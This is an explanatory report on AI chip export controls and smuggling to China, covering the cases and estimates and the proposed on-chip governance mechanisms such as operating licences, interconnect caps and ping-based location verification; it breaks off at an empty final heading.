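# Hardware-enabled chip governance and the Chip Security Act

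## Why does Washington want to know where AI chips are?

Hardware-enabled chip governance means building security features into a chip or its firmware that report how or where someone uses the chip, or limit that use. The proposals concern AI accelerators, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States bars exports of the most powerful accelerators to China unless the government grants a licence, but smugglers still get some of them there. Researchers at several American think tanks responded by proposing location verification, which uses evidence beyond the owner's word to check where a chip is. That idea became the core of the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in May 2025. In early December 2026, congressional leaders cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence policy law. The usefulness of location checks depends first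 on how many chips are diverted and at what point in their journey.

### What the export controls cover

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly to multiply large tables of numbers, which it does by running thousands of operations at once. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of this arithmetic. Many accelerators descend from graphics processing units, and the industry still calls them GPUs. Nvidia, a Californian company, has 80 to 95 per cent of the market, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The chips that matter here are Nvidia's H100 and H200, from its Hopper generation, and its newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200. Server makers typically mount eight in a machine for use in data centres.

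The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its list of controlled goods classifies the chips as 3A090 and computers or boards that contain them as 4A090. An exporter needs a licence to send either to China or Hong Kong, and so does any later owner who re-exports them. A Malaysian firm that lawfully buys a server from an American maker breaks American law if it ships the server on to Shanghai without a licence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that selling these chips inside China is legal under Chinese law, so the last dealers in the chain can trade more or less openly. The US controls also generally allow Chinese companies to rent restricted chips that stay in data centres abroad.

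Washington has changed which advanced chips can be sold to China several times. It imposed the first general controls on them in October 2022 and widened the controls a year later. In April 2025 the Commerce Department restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, then lifted that restriction in July. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to China, which The Wire China (2026) described as a reversal of years of export control policy. Blackwell chips have remained banned throughout.

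Buyers want the banned chips because they are much better. In mid-2025, before the H200 decision, Grunewald and Fist rated the best banned chip at about seven times the training performance of the best chip exporters could legally send to China, and two to three times that of the best Chinese design.

### How an exporter loses sight of a chip

Nvidia typically sells its chips to partner companies, which build them into servers and sell those to a cloud provider or an AI company, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. The sellers have little legal reason to find out where the servers end up. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the controls, an exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can fine a company without proving that it knew of a violation, but is reportedly reluctant to. Grunewald and Fist argue that exporters therefore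 check only as much as they must to stay out of legal trouble. Nvidia has answered that illicit trade would be a burden on its business. This has some merit, since heavy leakage through a country could lead BIS to extend the ban to it, but that risk is more distant than the revenue from a sale.

BIS lacks the capacity to do the checking itself. Its 2024 enforcement budget for all controlled goods was about $55 million, and a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit its investigations inside China, where the missing chips would be.

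Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. It usually starts with a sale that appears lawful. Grunewald and Fist describe a case that The Information, a technology news outlet, pieced together from procurement documents and interviews with smugglers. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there with its own website and email address. The order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, so the broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre and housed the chips there for some weeks before they left for China.

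Smugglers often change the labels for the last leg of the journey, and Chinese sellers have told reporters of shipments marked as tea or toys. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a November 2026 Bloomberg investigation carried by The Straits Times, describes a consignment of "storage chassis", priced at $264,108 each, that was flown from Malaysia to Shanghai in May 2025. That price is far too high for a storage chassis but about right for a server with Hopper chips. The shell company then disappears, Grunewald told Transformer in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Setting up such a company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, while investigators can take years to unravel it. Nvidia's inspection in the Malaysian case could establish only where the chips were on the day of the visit.

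### How many chips reach China

Nobody has counted the controlled chips that enter China. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) published two researchers' best guess that hundreds, or possibly a few thousand, would enter that year. The often repeated figure of about 140,000 chips for 2024 is an estimate from the same researchers' June 2025 study, which gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

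Grunewald and Fist reached their estimate by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total, to show how the totals spread. They modelled two routes into China. On the first, small shell companies buy from resellers in third countries, and the number of chips is the number of vendors in China multiplied by the average number each one sells. The Wall Street Journal had counted about 70 vendors advertising online, and their own search of three Chinese websites found a similar number, so they let the figure vary between 38 and 150. They assumed average sales of between 17 and 1,000 chips per vendor per month. On the second route, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts, order directly from server or chip makers, and send some of the chips to China. Grunewald and Fist weighted the two routes by probability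 and combined them.

The median estimate depends largely on a judgement about how many chips a typical smuggler sells. Seventy vendors would move about 14,000 chips a year by the first route at the bottom of the assumed sales range, and 840,000 at the top. The evidence for typical sales comes from journalists, who hear about big orders more readily than small ones, so the estimate may be too high. The paper notes that it could also be too low if the most professional operations have escaped the press altogether. The paper describes the result as an extrapolation from known cases, not a sum of confirmed ones, but people who quote the number tend to omit this caveat.

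In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated the scale of chip smuggling in two ways. The first started from public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing capacity). Epoch AI reduced this total to account for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second estimated sales on the Chinese grey market from vendors and their volumes. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. For 2024 alone the median is 169,000 chips, not far from the CNAS figure.

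The estimates share some sources, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Epoch AI took its vendor numbers for 2024 from Grunewald and Fist, and a third estimate, by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, starts from Grunewald and Fist's total for that year. In its estimate from diversion cases, Epoch AI assumes that journalists and authorities detect about a quarter of smuggling, but allows for anything between 10 and 80 per cent. It bases this rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for roughly nine-tenths of the alleged computing power in its list, and both were still allegations when it published.

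So the total is uncertain by a factor of five or more. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of all China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, though at the top of its range they made up most of it. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips provided between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. It is hard to decide how much to spend on enforcement when smuggling might be a marginal source of chips or the main one. Grunewald and Fist want location verification partly for this reason, because regular checks would show how many chips had gone missing and which exporter had sold them.

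### The cases, and what prosecutors have proved

The firmest case so far is from Houston, where Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, with the help of more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Epoch AI, relying on the plea deal, counts only 1,776 chips from Hao Global as having reached China.

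Prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reported in March 2026. According to the charges against Gong, workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company called "SANDKYAN" and prepared the goods for export as generic computer parts. The department announced the cases on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

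The alleged Super Micro scheme is far larger. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office, and an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, then had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers bought, though reports often give it as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors say most of the servers ended up in China, but the diversion they put a figure on is at least $510 million worth, over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

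The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working dummy servers to get past inspectors, first during an audit by the manufacturer and later during a visit by the Commerce Department. Before that visit, a surveillance camera filmed the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they then moved to the dummies. Super Micro said that the indictment named neither the company nor its chief executive, according to Fortune (2026), and prosecutors say the defendants deceived its compliance staff.

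Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud (a firm that mainly rents out accelerators) founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It is suspected of diverting chips to China because it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia's survey of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Where the other 50,000 went is not publicly known, and under Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none reached China. The Justice Department is investigating. In November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, an administrative step that needs no trial, citing a significant risk of involvement in diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

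Days after the blacklisting, Bloomberg reported that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed's founder. Its reporters had found the rack's serial number in documents that a Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, filed to secure a bank loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), with the rack as collateral. They typed the number into a public warranty database, which identified the hardware as a GB300 NVL72, a two-metre-tall rack built by Gigabyte of Taiwan. Gigabyte declined to say who it had sold the rack to, and Bloomberg said in the account carried by The Straits Times that it had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted hardware to the site.

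### Nvidia's changing account

Police in Singapore had already arrested three men over servers shipped to Malaysia when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a visit to Taiwan in 2025, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He argued that the systems were too big to smuggle, since a Blackwell rack weighs nearly two tonnes, and that a smuggler would lose access to Nvidia's parts and repairs. That summer the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. Nvidia repeated its denial to the newspaper, which found no evidence that the company knew of the sales, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*.

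The argument that AI servers are too heavy to smuggle now looks weak. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over 74 servers with Blackwell chips worth nearly $40 million. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation republished by The Business Times, quotes a text message from the indictment in which one defendant arranges transport: "Please ask the driver to prepare a forklift, electric preferred." The evidence also suggests that smuggled chips add substantially to China's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the publicly alleged cases alone, if true, equal about a quarter of the computing power that China made at home or imported legally. The smuggled share looks negligible only near the low end of published estimates.

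On 3 December 2026, Huang gave up the original claim, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He still maintained a narrower claim in his written testimony, saying he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

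That claim about knowledge is much harder to refute, but it is still open to challenge. The American prosecutions described here target buyers and middlemen, not Nvidia. However, The New York Times found shipping records for more than $800 million worth of equipment with Nvidia chips that went to Megaspeed in the eight months after Nvidia says it put the company on its block list. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. Asked how the chips had reached China, he placed the leak "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", several sales after Nvidia's own (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026).

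## What did CNAS, IAPS and RAND propose?

Paperwork and inspections no longer track a chip after a few sales, but a security feature inside the chip stays with it. Researchers at CNAS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and RAND, which does research largely for the US government, published proposals for such features in 2024. They described licences a chip would need to keep working, limits on how many chips can work together at full speed, and checks on where a chip is. The location checks looked closest to ready.

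### Better-secured chips for lighter controls

When BIS widened the chip controls in October 2023, it also asked the public to suggest hardware features that could limit the training of large AI models with dangerous capabilities. It suggested that it might exempt chips with such features, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), by Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, welcomed the request in its reply. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues published on 18 January 2024, takes its subtitle from the heading of the request. According to its abstract, which Longterm Wiki reproduces in *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper examines what such features could do for export policy, who might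 attack them, and how to protect them.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, came out ten days earlier. The CNAS group's term, "on-chip governance", meant much the same thing as the RAND group's "hardware-enabled mechanisms".

Their case is that because BIS cannot reliably track chips abroad, its export licence requirements apply to harmless buyers as well as dangerous ones. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri argue that this problem grows as chips and algorithms improve, because developers then need fewer chips to build a model with a given dangerous ability, and BIS has to restrict more products to keep that ability out of reach. Each new restriction burdens American firms and gives foreign companies a reason to design products without American parts. If a chip sold to Malaysia had a built-in way to verify that it was still there, or to prevent its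 use in a very large training cluster, BIS might not need to restrict those sales at all.

### What the chips can already do

Aarne, Fist and Withers pointed out that much of the technology was already in wide use. An iPhone has hardware that blocks unauthorised applications, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Many multiplayer games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to stop cheating.

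These systems depend on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret private key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine. With secure boot, a chip starts up only if the manufacturer has signed its firmware, the built-in software that runs it. Rollback protection stops the chip's owner from reinstalling older firmware. The chip stores the lowest version number it will accept, and that number can only go up. Petrie (2024) writes in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* that Nvidia's documentation indicates that the H100 has both features.

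The H100 also has a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that protects data from outsiders while the chip processes it. This helps the chip produce an attestation, a signed statement that proves the chip's identity or what software it runs. In principle, a company could use attestations to prove how much computation a training run used without handing over its code or data.

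Manufacturers built these features largely to protect a chip's owner from other people, but export enforcement has to protect the features from the owner. A smuggler's customer has physical access to the chip and unlimited time to tamper with it. Aarne, Fist and Withers therefore sort attackers by how much they will spend and whether they mind getting caught. A "minimally adversarial" user spends little and badly wants to avoid being caught. A "covertly adversarial" user will spend substantial sums but still wants to avoid detection, and an "openly adversarial" user will spend a great deal and doesn't mind being detected. IAPS later gave as examples American technology companies, international shell companies and the intelligence agencies of rogue states, respectively. Most of the buyers in the known smuggling cases seem covertly adversarial, since they used shell companies and false labels.

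Commercial security features offer little assurance against someone who attacks a chip openly. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri state that the H100's protections cannot withstand an attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS's design therefore adds a hardened security module, a small dedicated processor, to every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check for current firmware and, where required, a valid licence, and would block the chip if either was missing. Engineers would first make the hardware tamper-evident, so that interference left permanent marks for an inspector to find, and then work towards making it tamper-proof.

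### Operating licences

An operating licence is a digital permission without which a chip would stop working or slow down. In the CNAS design, the manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licence and periodically renew it. Some chipmakers already sell hardware with features they can switch off remotely in this way.

RAND's researchers examined a version called offline licensing, in which the licence pays for a fixed amount of work and the chip needs no permanent connection to the licensor. James Petrie, who credits both the RAND and the CNAS groups with the idea, worked out a minimal design in 2024. His licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number, and grants a number of clock cycles, the ticks by which a processor times its operations. The regulator signs it. The chip then does the following:

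1. When it starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance makes sense, and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
2. If it finds no valid licence, it asks for one and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
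4. While it works, it counts the meter down. At zero it stops and looks for the next licence.

Petrie's example licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for such a chip, that lasts about a week of continuous use. He chose clock cycles over more refined measures because every chip can count them and the aim was only to turn chips on or off. One drawback for honest users is that switching a chip off forfeits whatever remains on the current licence.

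The regulator's private key signs the licences, and the manufacturer's private key signs the firmware that checks them, so anyone who stole either key could defeat the system. Petrie thinks that a regulator should decide who gets a licence, since a chipmaker would have commercial reasons not to refuse its customers, but that the chipmaker could distribute the licence files from its existing servers. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri suggest that each licence could require the agreement of several parties, including both governments and companies.

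In theory, this is the strongest of the proposals, because a stolen chip becomes useless when its licence runs out. It does less against smuggling through shell companies. A front company in Malaysia that ordered chips in its own name could keep applying for licences the same way and pass them to the real user in China. Petrie acknowledges that a smuggler would have to make false applications, and relies on random inspections to expose them. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri would pair the licence with location verification, so that the regulator has some evidence of where a chip is before renewing its licence.

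They also say that offline licensing does not imply a power to shut chips down at will, and that they do not want such a power. How different the two are in practice depends on how long a licence lasts. If a regulator stops issuing licences, the chips stop working when their current licences run out, which could be a week later, or much longer if the owner holds several. Petrie sees the ability to halt chips in an emergency as one advantage of licensing, because regulators could withhold licences if someone discovered very dangerous capabilities in a new AI system.

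Estimates of how long this would take differ because they refer to different levels of security. Petrie thought engineers could produce a rough firmware version in three months and a sturdier one in six, and that manufacturers could have it on existing chips within a year. He compared the task with the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, which were probably harder to build because the chip had to detect what kind of work it was doing. A firmware version would remain open to physical attack, though he expected such an attack to be difficult to repeat across thousands of chips. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of serious technical effort to make the hardware itself secure enough.

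### The fixed set

Kulp and his colleagues also proposed limiting how chips work together. Developers train the most advanced models on very large clusters, sometimes more than 100,000 H100s, whose chips must constantly exchange intermediate results over extremely fast links. Under the proposal, a manufacturer would sell chips in what the RAND paper called a fixed set. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, which credits the idea to Kulp and colleagues, describes this as a small group of closely linked chips that are hard to network with chips outside the group. The buyer could run finished models or train small ones on the set, but would struggle to combine hundreds of sets into a supercomputer.

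*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work. The manufacturer assembles the chips into a pod and authorises each one to connect only to the others. The chips can still communicate with hardware outside the pod, but only slowly. A root of trust, a secure component on which the other checks depend, verifies the connections. The chips also test themselves for altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and shut down if they find either. In principle, no regulator has to issue anything after the sale, because the manufacturer sets the permissions at assembly. But chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and the pod will reject replacements unless someone has a secure way to add them.

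The same paper describes an alternative called the adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identities of other chips before exchanging data with them. It also enforces a maximum number of partners, which only a regulator or another trusted body can change. If that body lowers the maximum, the chips limit or cut their connections. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri also favour limits that the exporter can update, which they call "bandwidth bottlenecking", because training methods can change several times during the life of one hardware generation.

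To enforce a cap firmly, a chip would probably have to encrypt everything it sends to other chips, so that whoever holds the decryption keys could decide which chips can communicate. The H100 can encrypt traffic to and from its host computer, but O'Gara and colleagues believed it would need more circuitry to encrypt the direct links between chips. They thought later chips might include this anyway, because AI companies want to stop thieves from intercepting their models during training.

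The fixed set would make smuggled chips less valuable for training frontier models, though it would not stop anyone from smuggling them. It might also let Washington sell advanced chips to buyers it does not fully trust. The approach depends heavily on how companies train models now. O'Gara and colleagues warn that developers are getting better at training across separate clusters with slow connections, and that further progress would weaken limits of this kind more than it would weaken licences or location checks. They also leave open which component should enforce the limit, since a network switch can detect only the devices directly connected to it and data centres mix equipment from many suppliers. That makes it hard to say when the fixed set could be ready. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a set of recommendations to BIS, lists it alongside licences and location checks, and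 warns that some of these mechanisms may need years of research before anyone can implement them securely.

### Location verification

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by Brass and Aarne in May 2024, made location checks a prominent proposal. It compared three ways to find out where a chip is. In the most familiar one, the chip works out its own position from satellite signals, as a phone does with GPS, and reports it. This can be accurate to a few metres, but metal and radio interference in data centres make the signals hard to receive, and researchers have faked GPS signals with equipment that cost about $200. In 2013, a team from the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything.

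A chip can also report which mobile phone masts, wireless routers or internet addresses are nearby. In a city, this typically locates the chip to within 50 to 500 metres, but it relies on public networks with a long record of abuse and usually requires an antenna. Brass and Aarne preferred ping-based verification, which times a signal between the chip and servers at known locations. This method is much less precise, with an error of 10 to 1,000 kilometres, but much harder to fake.

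They argue that smuggling can be caught even with this much imprecision, because an export officer only needs to confirm that a chip is not in a restricted country. The general problem of locating a chip anywhere in the world still had unsolved difficulties, but they thought a solution to the narrower one was "probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible". Places close to a restricted country remain difficult to check. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and Seoul is about 600 kilometres from Qingdao on the Chinese coast.

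Each chip would need its own private key and software that signs replies with it, so that the servers can verify which chip replied. The private key would stay inside the chip, and whoever runs the checks would hold the matching public key. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri thought that Nvidia's attestation service for the H100, then in early access, might already provide the core of this. The check would show only the chip's approximate location, not what the chip is doing.

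A location check shows BIS which chips need explaining, including those that have stopped responding, but it does not directly prevent anything. Brass and Aarne recommend a central registry of each chip's buyer and declared location, so that a regulator can compare the declared locations with the results of the checks. They also mention region locking, in which a chip that cannot prove its location would stop working or lose some of its connection speed, much as many printers reject cartridges sold in another region. This would combine a location check with one of the restrictive mechanisms, and they leave its design to others.

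They mainly found that chipmakers could feasibly add a software-only version soon and at relatively low cost. By December 2024, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri had named country-level location verification as an example of a mechanism that companies could implement immediately, while asking for more research on the others. Location verification had several advantages over the other mechanisms. It needed no new circuitry, so in principle an update could add it to existing chips, and it only had to establish which country a chip was in. Its errors would also do less damage. A false alarm about location would lead to an inspection or a phone call, whereas a fault in an operating licence could stop a paying customer's data centre.

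However, software-only checks share the weaknesses of the chip they run on, including its vulnerability to anyone with physical access. Brass and Aarne believed their method would discourage most smugglers from trying to fake a location, but that moderately and highly capable attackers could still manipulate it. They considered the checks ready in the sense that they would soon be useful against people who want to avoid attention, a lower standard than CNAS had set for chips sold openly to China.

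### What they asked of Washington

Aarne, Fist and Withers wanted the White House to set up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. The group would work to get security mechanisms into every export-controlled data-centre chip, and its staff would come from the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Science Foundation and the intelligence agencies. They also proposed a public prize for anyone who found weaknesses in the security of existing chips, and talks with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, because only a few countries are important to the supply chain.

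CNAS's most original suggestion was to use a kind of advance market commitment to get companies to pay for the work. In an ordinary commitment of this kind, a government guarantees a market for a product, such as a vaccine, before anyone has developed it. Under the CNAS version, the Commerce Department would promise chipmakers continued or better access to foreign markets if they built certain security features. It might agree not to extend the export controls to new countries, or to relax its policy of refusing licences for lower-risk customers in China. This would cost the taxpayer nothing, and companies had already learned from the controls how much revenue they could lose when a market closed.

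The December paper made this more specific. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri noted that exporters to countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam needed a licence but could expect to receive one. They suggested keeping that presumption of approval for chips with secure location verification and applying a presumption of denial to chips without it. For a chipmaker, this is more of a threat than a reward, because it would have to add a feature to keep the treatment it already had. They also asked for public research funding and common security standards, which would let BIS issue a rule without writing its own technical requirements.

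O'Gara and colleagues were more cautious about how far governments could relax the controls. They thought governments would need extremely high confidence in the hardware before removing existing restrictions, and would probably want other layers of defence even then. They considered it more feasible for secure chips to spare additional countries from new restrictions. That would benefit Nvidia much less than the reopening of China, but imperfect technology could plausibly achieve it.

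### The doubts

These proposals came with substantial caveats. Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote that the mechanisms would be useful only if they withstood active attempts to defeat them, and that they would still require tracking who owned each chip and, in some cases, physical inspections. Brass and Aarne called their study an initial introduction and had not settled where to put the servers. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri acknowledged that some of the ideas they liked might prove ineffective or counterproductive, and declined to argue strongly for any particular design.

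The US National Security Agency's Clipper chip was supposed to make communications more secure, but contained a back door through which officials could read private data. Fist and his co-authors cite it as the kind of mechanism to avoid, and warn that a rushed design could force a choice between security and usability. They prefer to compare their proposal to Apple's Secure Enclave, the module that protects an iPhone. That comparison is a little flattering, since Apple's module mostly serves the phone's owner, while an export-control mechanism may have to act against the owner's wishes.

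O'Gara and colleagues based their list of open problems on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They put protection against physical tampering first, because the attackers might include states. They worried that a careless design could leak trade secrets or give governments a new means of surveillance, and that one mechanism might not suit the many ways companies build their clusters. They still wanted research to start before anyone knew which policies would need it, because chips take a long time to change. They aimed to give governments and developers tools that they could later choose whether to use.

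### Later hardware designs

Researchers have since designed hardware that would do more than report a location. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would put a processor beside the AI chip to check each computation against a set of rules. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently destroying the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. According to *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), the rules could cap the total computation in a training run or let a developer prove that it had not used certain data, and several countries could agree on them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explores how engineers might build this hardware and argues that it should be deployed by 2027 to be most useful.

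The embedded off-switch, another 2025 design, is narrower and closer to the original operating licence. It moves the licence check into a small block of circuitry that treats everything outside itself as untrusted. The block generates a fresh random number and accepts only a licence that the licensor has signed for that number, so an old licence cannot be reused. Manufacturers could put several different versions of the block on each chip, which would force an attacker to defeat all of them. The design requires new silicon, so companies could not add it to chips they have already sold.

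## How can a timed signal show where a chip is?

In ping-based verification, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is close to the landmark. The method can show that a chip sold to a Malaysian company is still far from China, but not which building it is in.

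### Why GPS and network addresses are weak evidence

Timing is the least precise of the methods that Brass and Aarne compared in their IAPS paper, but they preferred it because a chip's owner has much less control over the result.

People can fake civilian GPS signals because the signals are not encrypted, and anyone who controls the chip's reporting software can send any position. Receivers that resist false signals usually need extra parts, such as several antennas, and armed forces keep the encrypted signals for themselves. A follow-up design note from IAPS still describes a use for satellites near difficult borders, where owners could install antennas to receive authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo system.

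Every machine on the internet has a network address, and commercial databases match these addresses to places, but an address belongs to the connection, not to the hardware. *CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015), a paper on checking where internet users are, notes that a proxy server or a virtual private network (VPN) can defeat such a lookup. A chip in Shenzhen that sends its traffic through a VPN server in Kuala Lumpur appears to have a Malaysian address. The databases also make mistakes, or at least disagree with better evidence, when nobody is trying to hide a location. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) cites earlier work on the anonymity network Tor, which found 194 of 6,042 relays in a different country from the one in the database.

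### The distance bound

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum. In the glass of an optical fibre it travels at about two-thirds of that speed, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The landmark notes when it sends its message and when the reply arrives, and the difference is the round-trip time. Because the signal has to cover the distance twice,

distance ≤ 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2.

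Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. The true distance is usually well below this limit because internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to a website in New York that might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It would travel 11,050 kilometres to reach a place about 7,500 kilometres away.

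Suppose a company has declared that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in that city receives the chip's reply after 3 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 kilometres. This rules out China but does not quite prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because Singapore is also about 300 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, and a reply from there over fibre would take at least about 25 milliseconds. The southern coast of Hainan island is closer, at roughly 1,900 kilometres, so a rule meant to exclude every data centre in China would need a limit nearer 19 milliseconds.

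Now suppose the reply takes 40 milliseconds. The chip could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometres, an area that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. Someone may have smuggled it, or it may be where the company said, on a slow or indirect connection. The measurement can't show which, so it justifies only another measurement and perhaps a question to the owner.

The method is useful against smugglers because an owner can easily make a chip look farther away, by holding back its replies or sending them by a longer route, but to make it look nearer would have to get a reply to the landmark sooner than the distance allows. A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen can turn a 30-millisecond reply into a 60-millisecond one, but can't produce a 3-millisecond one by adding delay.

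VPNs face the same obstacle because the detour through the VPN server takes time. Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *BFT-PoLoc* with eight machines in Europe and South America that claimed to be in the United States. Without a VPN, the measurements were consistent with each machine being at least 5,000 kilometres from its claimed location. Sending the traffic through an American VPN server increased that distance to more than 9,000 kilometres in the worst cases. The VPN would have fooled an IP address database, but the added delay made the claimed locations look more suspicious.

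The bound assumes that signals travel through fibre. Radio and laser links through air or space can be faster, so a cautious regulator could use the speed of light in a vacuum instead. The 3-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 450 kilometres, and the limit for excluding Shenzhen would fall from 25 milliseconds to about 17. No adversary could beat this limit by finding a faster medium, but many chips that are where their owners say they are would fail to meet it. Based on some trials with real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought this might happen in more than half of cases.

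### Where the landmarks go

A landmark can rule out a restricted country only if the chip replies fast enough to show that it is closer to the landmark than the border is. The landmark therefore needs to be close to the chip and, if possible, far from the border. If the landmark is 1,000 kilometres from restricted territory, the reply must take less than 10 milliseconds, but at 50 kilometres it must arrive within half a millisecond.

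Brass and Aarne therefore thought that North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would each need only several landmarks. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, each landmark might cover only a single large city or its surroundings. They estimated that the whole world would need several dozen at most. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) gives a higher figure, fewer than 500, for good accuracy worldwide, but says a network concentrated around smuggling routes could be smaller. The two figures are for somewhat different tasks, and estimating where a machine is takes more landmarks than showing that it is outside China.

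The hardware is cheap. A landmark can be an ordinary server, and the IAPS design note suggests renting servers from cloud companies. Brass and Aarne made what they called extremely tentative estimates of $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to house and maintain it. At the top of those ranges, 48 landmarks would cost $456,000 in the first year. Brass and Aarne put the cost of a complete system at less than $1 million over several years.

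A server's network connection matters more than the server itself. Some cloud companies carry traffic over private networks that add delay before a message reaches the local internet provider, so data centres connected directly to chip owners' internet providers are preferable, according to the design note. In countries with less developed networks, a message between two buildings in the same city may leave the country and come back. So a landmark across town from a chip can produce a worse measurement than one farther away with a better connection.

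### Turning delay into distance

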